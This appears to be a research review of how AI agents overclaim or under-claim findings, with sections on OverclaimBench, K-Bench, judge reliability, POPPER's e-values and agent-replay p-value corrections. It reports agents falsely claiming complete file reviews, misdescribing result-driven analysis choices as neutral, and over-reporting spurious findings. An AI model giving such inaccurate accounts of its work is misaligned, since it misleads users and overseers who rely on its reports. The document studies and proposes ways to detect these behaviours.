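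Their test, OverclaimBench, gave twelve models five tasks that involve reviewing many files, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review. Software then checked the logs, and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. The reports on those 774 runs divide as follows:

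| Report on an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Explicitly claims a complete review | 52.8% |
| Doesn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admits the gap | 19.6% |

The first two rows make up the 80.4% that Smyth and colleagues call misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proof files but reported having read all of them in full. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but in another 66% it did not mention that the work was incomplete. Counting only explicit false claims would have made it look much more honest than it was.

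Each task contained planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their reports let the user know to check further.

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate some of the reading to subagents. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, which they describe as no improvement in honesty. But fewer reviews were incomplete (195 of 600, down from 342), so the share of all runs with misleading reports, which is what matters to someone receiving them, fell from 46% to 30.5%.

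These rates come from tasks that the researchers designed to be demanding, because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) used real requests instead. They gave nine models the first message from each of 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, their company's platform for scientific work. Three judge models read the answers, opened the output files and tagged any failures.

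Overclaiming was the most common tag, applied to 31.4% of assessments. It was more common when the user had attached files (33.9%) than when they had not (25.4%). The rate varied widely between models given the same requests, from under 10% for two models to over 44% for two others.

The judges also scored scientific accuracy at 6.22 out of 10 and communication at 7.33, and every model scored higher on communication. Brueckner and colleagues conclude that the models present their work better than they do it. They may be right, but this gap doesn't measure overclaiming, because a clear and well-organised answer can still make modest claims.

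A report can also give a wrong explanation for a correct result. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two other models, the result looked right but came from incorrect reasoning that failed when conditions changed. The samples are too small to show that the models differ. One agent correctly used the evidence to reject a misleading hint, then defended its own method with physics that its data contradicted. The paper proposes giving agents a case where the standard method is known to fail and scoring whether they notice.

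Human editing is the simplest remedy for such reports. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, the researchers edited their system's paper in two rounds, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims about the results.

### How reliable are the model judges?

All the 2026 measures of wording above, apart from the physics test, depend on language models as judges. The researchers checked these judges in quite different ways:

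| Measure | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SciConBench, precision | Judge and doctor; two doctors | 70%; 69% of facts |
| SciConBench, recall | Judge and doctor; two doctors | 85%; 83% of facts |
| SmoothScore | Judge and annotator; two annotators | 56%; 58% of exact scores |
| RIGOURATE | Panel of models and two evaluators, 30 claims each | 0.62 (1 is perfect) |
| K-Bench | Three judge models | About 0.36 (1 is perfect) |
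| OverclaimBench | One judge, eight times | 91.1% of runs unanimous |

In SciConBench and SmoothScore, the judge agrees with a person about as often as another person does, but people often disagree about whether a sentence goes beyond its evidence. The two doctors disagreed about three facts in ten. In SmoothScore, the annotator found material smoothing in only 62% of the claims the judge had flagged. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but such disagreements alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 27% versus 93%.

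The K-Bench figure of 0.36 is an estimate of the judges' agreement beyond chance, calculated from the published shares. At least one judge tagged 54.4% of runs for overclaiming, at least two tagged 26.9%, and all three tagged 12.9%. Any of these could be reported as the rate at which the agents overclaim. The judges may also be biased towards or against particular models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was both a judge and one of the models being judged, gave Claude Opus 5 a score 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did.

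The OverclaimBench judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had an easier task because software had already established which files the agent touched. It only had to classify the report's statements about them. Smyth and colleagues had it classify all 774 incomplete runs eight times. When its labels for a run differed, it was mostly between an explicit false claim and an unmentioned gap, so the differences hardly affect the 80.4%. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that the judge repeats every time.

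### Which measures would notice an under-claim?

The weakest sentence about the nurses, that it remains unclear whether heart rate differed, is plainly wrong. Most of these measures would not penalise it:

| Measure | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Coding of summaries | No error, because the accurate sentence is "restricted" as well |
| SmoothScore | No penalty, and it might not count as a conclusion at all |
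| RIGOURATE | A score near 0, the best possible |
| SciConBench | Lower recall, and lower precision if the reference contradicts it |
| OverclaimBench | None, because it checks only what the agent says it did |
| K-Bench | Perhaps a lower accuracy score, mixed in with other errors |
| Physics simulation | None, because it looks for unsound explanations |

The coding of summaries can detect under-claiming when a summary narrows a general conclusion, but not when it makes a firm finding sound doubtful. Similarly, OverclaimBench labels every run that touched all the files as complete, so it would miss an agent that read everything but reported reading only a quick sample.

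Of these measures, therefore, only SciConBench would reliably detect both missing and overstated findings. Training a model to improve its SmoothScore or RIGOURATE score could make it hedge everything. The fault-finding responses in Balani and Panda's experiment would probably score well on both of those measures, even though they cast doubt on a real effect.

In a case study, James and colleagues scored four wordings of one finding, from cautious to exaggerated. Adding a fifth wording that denies the finding could be an easy way to test a measure of overclaiming and under-claiming. A measure that detects both would score the denial worse than the accurate wording.

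## Can overclaims be held to a fixed rate, and at what cost?

The simplest control is to let the computed evidence label limit the verdict. A pipeline like VERITAS could change any YES to INCONCLUSIVE unless the label is SUPPORTED.

This rule would, by definition, bring the VERITAS overclaim rate to zero. Stoffl and colleagues did not test it, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of a stronger version that replaces every verdict with the label. If runs without a verdict count as errors, accuracy would fall by about 6 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and rise by about 5 with the open-weight models. But the correct verdicts that GPT-5.2 would lose did not follow from its own statistics.

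The rule can't repair bad statistics, so it would leave the false-refutation rate unchanged. It also can't stop an agent from searching for an analysis that earns SUPPORTED. Passing one automatic check may mean little if the system has optimised for it. In *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 43 of 60 RNA designs satisfied the predictor the system had optimised for, but only one satisfied all three predictors.

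Holding false claims to a fixed rate therefore requires a method that accounts for how the agent searched.

### POPPER and e-values

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a system that tests a broad hypothesis through a series of narrower ones. One of their examples is that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. Each round has four steps:

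1. A design agent proposes something measurable that should differ if the hypothesis is true, such as a correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and that of related genes. It sees the results of earlier tests and the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data.
2. A second model scores how relevant the test is to the main hypothesis, and the system discards tests with low scores.
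3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total. If the total reaches 1/α, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit of three or five tests.

POPPER is named after Karl Popper's principle that scientists should try to falsify hypotheses, but it tries to falsify the null hypothesis of no relationship. It can return "validated" or "not validated", but not "refuted".

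An e-value is a non-negative number whose average over repeated studies is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a $1 bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence that the null is false. Huang and colleagues convert a p-value, p, to an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is fixed between 0 and 1. The figures in their ZAP70 example imply κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p.

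Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 every time and end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. Likewise, an agent can stop as soon as the product reaches 20, and its chance of accepting a false hypothesis is at most 5%. Ordinary p-values don't give this protection, because an agent that keeps running tests until one gives a p-value below 0.05 will eventually get one, even if the hypothesis is false.

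With α = 0.05, four invented tests give these totals:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 40.3 |

After three tests the total is still below 20. The fourth takes it past the threshold, and POPPER would accept the hypothesis.

This protection makes real findings harder to detect. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, would give the first three tests a joint p-value of 0.006, which is clearly significant, but it assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody decided when to stop by looking at the results. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by itself, so a study with 80% power at the usual 0.05 level would have only about 27%. More tests can make up for this, but any p-value above 0.25 lowers the total, and a p-value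 of 1 halves it. The totals in the ZAP70 example are consistent only if a test that failed to run also halved the evidence, so faulty code can make POPPER miss a finding.

### What POPPER accepted and what it missed

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from six fields (DiscoveryBench) and on two sets of 20 genes that affect the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data. They set α at 0.10, so the total had to reach only 10. Each cell gives the share of false hypotheses accepted, then the share of true ones:

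| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| Self-Refine (code revised after criticism) | 11.7% / 47.6% | 10.0% / 18.3% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| ReAct (reasoning and code in turn) | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

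POPPER kept false claims close to the 10% limit and missed 36% to 42% of the true hypotheses. Not all of these misses are under-claims. The answers for the two gene sets came from a separate gene-editing experiment, and some of the effects it found may not appear in the databases POPPER searched.

With Fisher's method, the system missed fewer true hypotheses but accepted up to three times as many false ones as the limit allows. The two versions differ in how well they separate true hypotheses from false ones, as well as in threshold. Discrimination (d′), calculated from these rates, is about 1.6 for POPPER on all three sets and 1.1 to 1.5 for Fisher's method. It is less clear whether the relevance check improves discrimination. On interleukin-2, d′ was about 1.7 without the check, so there it seems mainly to have reduced false claims while increasing missed findings.

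The 5% or 10% limit is a mathematical guarantee, but only under three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every narrower test must be true as well.
- Each p-value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen.
- The decision to stop must depend only on data that the agents have already used.

Software can enforce the third. The first two depend on the models' judgement and code, and the guarantee failed with weaker models. The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses under the same 10% limit. With OpenAI's o1, it accepted 3.1% but found only 33.6% of the true ones. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones would probably write better tests.

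Huang and colleagues describe a false positive for the hypothesis that the gene RAB39A regulates interleukin-2. The design agent proposed a sensible test of whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent tested only whether the variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself, in a type of white blood cell that may not produce interleukin-2. The resulting p-value was highly significant but irrelevant to the hypothesis. Because e-values from separate tests are multiplied together, one irrelevant p-value of 0.000001, which becomes an e-value of 500, outweighs several valid tests that failed to support the hypothesis.

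They also had o1 sort 128 failed runs by cause, and people agreed with 93.3% of the labels they checked. The most common cause was misinterpreting a p-value (35.9%), followed by tests too weak to address the hypothesis (28.1%) and tests that did not follow from it (17.2%). Weak tests lead mostly to missed findings, while irrelevant ones can lead to false claims. The relevance check was somewhat lenient, rating about 85% of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77% for human raters.

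Huang and colleagues also conclude that POPPER matched nine human experts, because its error rates did not differ significantly from theirs. The comparison used only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so it could easily have missed a large difference.

### From one claim to many

The share of claims that are false depends partly on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, so accepting at most 10% of false hypotheses doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of claims are false. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a further step that controls the false discovery rate.

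The step, called the e-BH procedure, ranks the e-values of all K hypotheses from largest to smallest and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(k × α). With ten hypotheses and a target rate α of 10%, a claim accepted alone needs an e-value of at least 100, but five claims accepted together need only 20 each. The guarantee holds even if the tests are related, which is likely when one agent proposes them all.

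In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents look for patterns in how AI models behave, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Without statistical control, between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false. With the e-BH procedure, the false share fell to around the 10% target, though it exceeded the target on some tasks. The procedure also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average, for the same number of queries to the model.

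Part of that loss probably occurred because half the queries now went to testing patterns instead of looking for them. Another part comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, since a higher maximum means every claim needs stronger evidence. Madras and colleagues propose DISCO, a method that uses the number of hypotheses actually tested, and it made more true discoveries at the same target rate. In DISCO's standard form, the agent that chooses the next hypothesis sees only rough bands of evidence, not the results themselves.

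The 36% figure may not carry over to scientific data. An agent that studies a model can collect new answers from it at any time, but one that studies a fixed set of patients can't get fresh data for each test.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

POPPER keeps its design agent away from the data. Many researchers want the opposite, an agent that looks at the data, tries several analyses and changes its mind. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, allow this and correct the p-value afterwards. They rely on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. The procedure is:

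1. Run the agent once on the full dataset. It reports an analysis with a p-value, p.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the reported code on each. Call a subsample favourable if its p-value is p or lower.
3. Start fresh agents with the original prompt, some on favourable subsamples and some on the others. Record how often they choose the same analysis as the first agent.
4. Calculate the corrected p-value:

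corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

Here a₁ is the share of agents on favourable subsamples that choose the analysis, and a₀ is the share on the other subsamples. If the two shares are equal, the results did not influence the choice and p stays the same. If agents choose the analysis mainly when it looks good, p rises. This is because, when there is no effect, a p-value this low occurs in a proportion p of all datasets, but in a larger proportion of those where the agent would report this analysis.

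In one example, Gunsilius and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna the survey data on immigration and welfare and asked it to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. The agent tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.0123). In its log, it called the extra tests a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Fresh agents chose the same analysis on 15.8% of 500 favourable subsamples and 6.4% of 500 others. The corrected p-value is 0.030, about 2.4 times the original but still significant.

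The correction was much larger in simulations where nothing had an effect. The data described an invented employment programme with 2,000 participants, and the prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. After correction, the result was still significant in 5.1% of datasets. In a second test, which used data from three real studies and a treatment that could not have had any effect, the share fell from 97.1% to 5.9%. Other models reported false findings less often in the simulated programme, with rates of 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5.

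To measure missed findings, Gunsilius and colleagues made the programme raise employment and compared three ways of detecting an effect:

| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's analysis on new data | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

For the smaller effect, the corrected test missed half of the findings, while a test chosen in advance missed about a fifth. This comparison slightly exaggerates the loss, because in 12 of the 99 datasets the agent had chosen an outcome that the programme didn't affect, so a non-significant result was correct. Excluding those datasets, the corrected test detected the effect 56.3% of the time. A researcher who already knows which test to run should still specify it in advance. One who can collect a second dataset of the same size would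 do better to repeat the agent's analysis on it.

Some findings are lost because the agents never choose the same analysis again. In the simulation without effects, this happened with 19 of the 99 analyses, even after 640 replays each. The method then can't calculate a p-value and treats the result as non-significant. A true finding from an unusual analysis would be lost in the same way. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a single p-value requires hundreds of replays.

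The correction is valid only under certain conditions:

- The original p-value would have been valid if someone had chosen the analysis in advance.
- The agents describe their analyses accurately and recognise when two are the same.
- The prompt does not depend on the data. If a researcher reads the first result and asks for another attempt, the correction doesn't cover that choice.
- The agents favour good-looking results about as strongly on subsamples as on the full dataset.

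The last condition is the hardest to check. An effect that stands out among 2,000 people may disappear among 200, and agents that no longer detect it may choose differently. The theory also requires each subsample to be a small fraction of the data, but in the immigration example each subsample contained 16 of the 46 countries.

Agents often try to correct their own p-values by counting the tests they ran, but this works less well than replaying the agent. In a study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replaying it gave 0.053. Other copies of the agent counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests on subsamples of the same data, so the size of the correction depends on the data the agent happens to see. These corrections can also hide real effects. On 49 simulated datasets in which the agent reported the same true effect, 30 findings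 survived the agent's own treatment of the p-value, and 39 survived a correction for how it had selected the analysis.

### The m-value asks a different question

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which describes how a result varies across different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how it would vary if researchers repeated the same analysis on new data. The m-value is twice the share of analyses, in a pool of acceptable ones, whose estimates are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. If 2% of the analyses gave an estimate as low as the reported one or lower, m would be 0.04.

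Miao and colleagues build the pool with a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. They add neutral agents to their experiment with opposing personas and include every statistical model that passes an AI review, not only the one each agent reports. For the immigration question, this yielded 4,392 analyses for about $100. The middle 95% had Z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so analyses of the same data that passed review ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one.

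Miao and colleagues then placed 897 analyses by human teams in this pool. If the teams' analyses were random draws from it, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the teams' significant results and 16.7% among the agents'. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. The excess may partly reflect differences between people and agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

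The m-value does not limit the rate of false claims. If a hidden confounder biases every analysis in the pool in the same direction, a false result will look typical. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for their immigration finding, using a pool of 811 analyses by newer agents. The finding was therefore unremarkable among the alternatives, although replays showed that the agent had favoured it for its significance.

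Miao and colleagues do not measure how many true findings a low m-value would cast doubt on. Many could be affected in fields where most analysts make the same mistake. An analysis that adjusts for a confounder everyone else has missed may be the only correct one, but it would have a low m-value because the others don't make that adjustment. The m-value is therefore better suited to choosing which results to check further than to rejecting them.

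It also depends on which agents contribute to the pool. Rebuilding the pool with OpenAI's Codex changed little, with 93% agreement on which human results fell below 0.05. But personas may have less effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the gap between agents with opposing beliefs using the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but found almost no gap with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. If newer agents all try the same few analyses, the pool will be narrower and a larger number of defensible results will look extreme.

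### Making agents attack their own claims

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent's analysis should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would look for confounders, measurement errors and arbitrary choices that could explain the result, and reviewers would use agents to test submitted papers in the same way. A claim would remain a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it. Fa and Culjak argue that agents remove the usual excuse for skipping such checks, because trying to refute a claim now takes as little effort as the original analysis.

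They cite POPPER as evidence that this is feasible, but the two approaches treat a failed check differently. In POPPER, a weak result lowers the total evidence, and later results can make up for it. If a single failed check is enough to reject a claim, each added check causes more real effects to be rejected. A real effect that faces five independent checks, each with 80% power, passes all five only 33% of the time. Checks on the same data are not independent, so fewer real effects would be rejected than this figure implies, but the number would still grow with each check.

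Fa and Culjak's example shows how easily an attack could produce a false refutation. They gave two agents the same US health survey and asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other for evidence of no correlation. For every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, the first agent found a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second found a score 0.005 points higher (interval 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, p = 0.855).

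The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis does not rule out the effect that the first one found, although Fa and Culjak present these conclusions as conflicting. A reviewer who took p = 0.855 as a successful attack would be mistaking a failure to detect an effect for evidence that there is none.

Fa and Culjak do not measure missed findings. The proposal would probably increase them if it rewarded agents for any doubt they raised, as happened with the extra critic in VERITAS and with the pipelines that learned to answer "uncertain". A stricter standard would limit this increase by counting an attack as a refutation only if it finds an error in the original analysis, or if a defensible alternative analysis rules out an effect large enough to matter. A non-significant result from a weaker analysis would then leave the claim uncertain rather than refuted.
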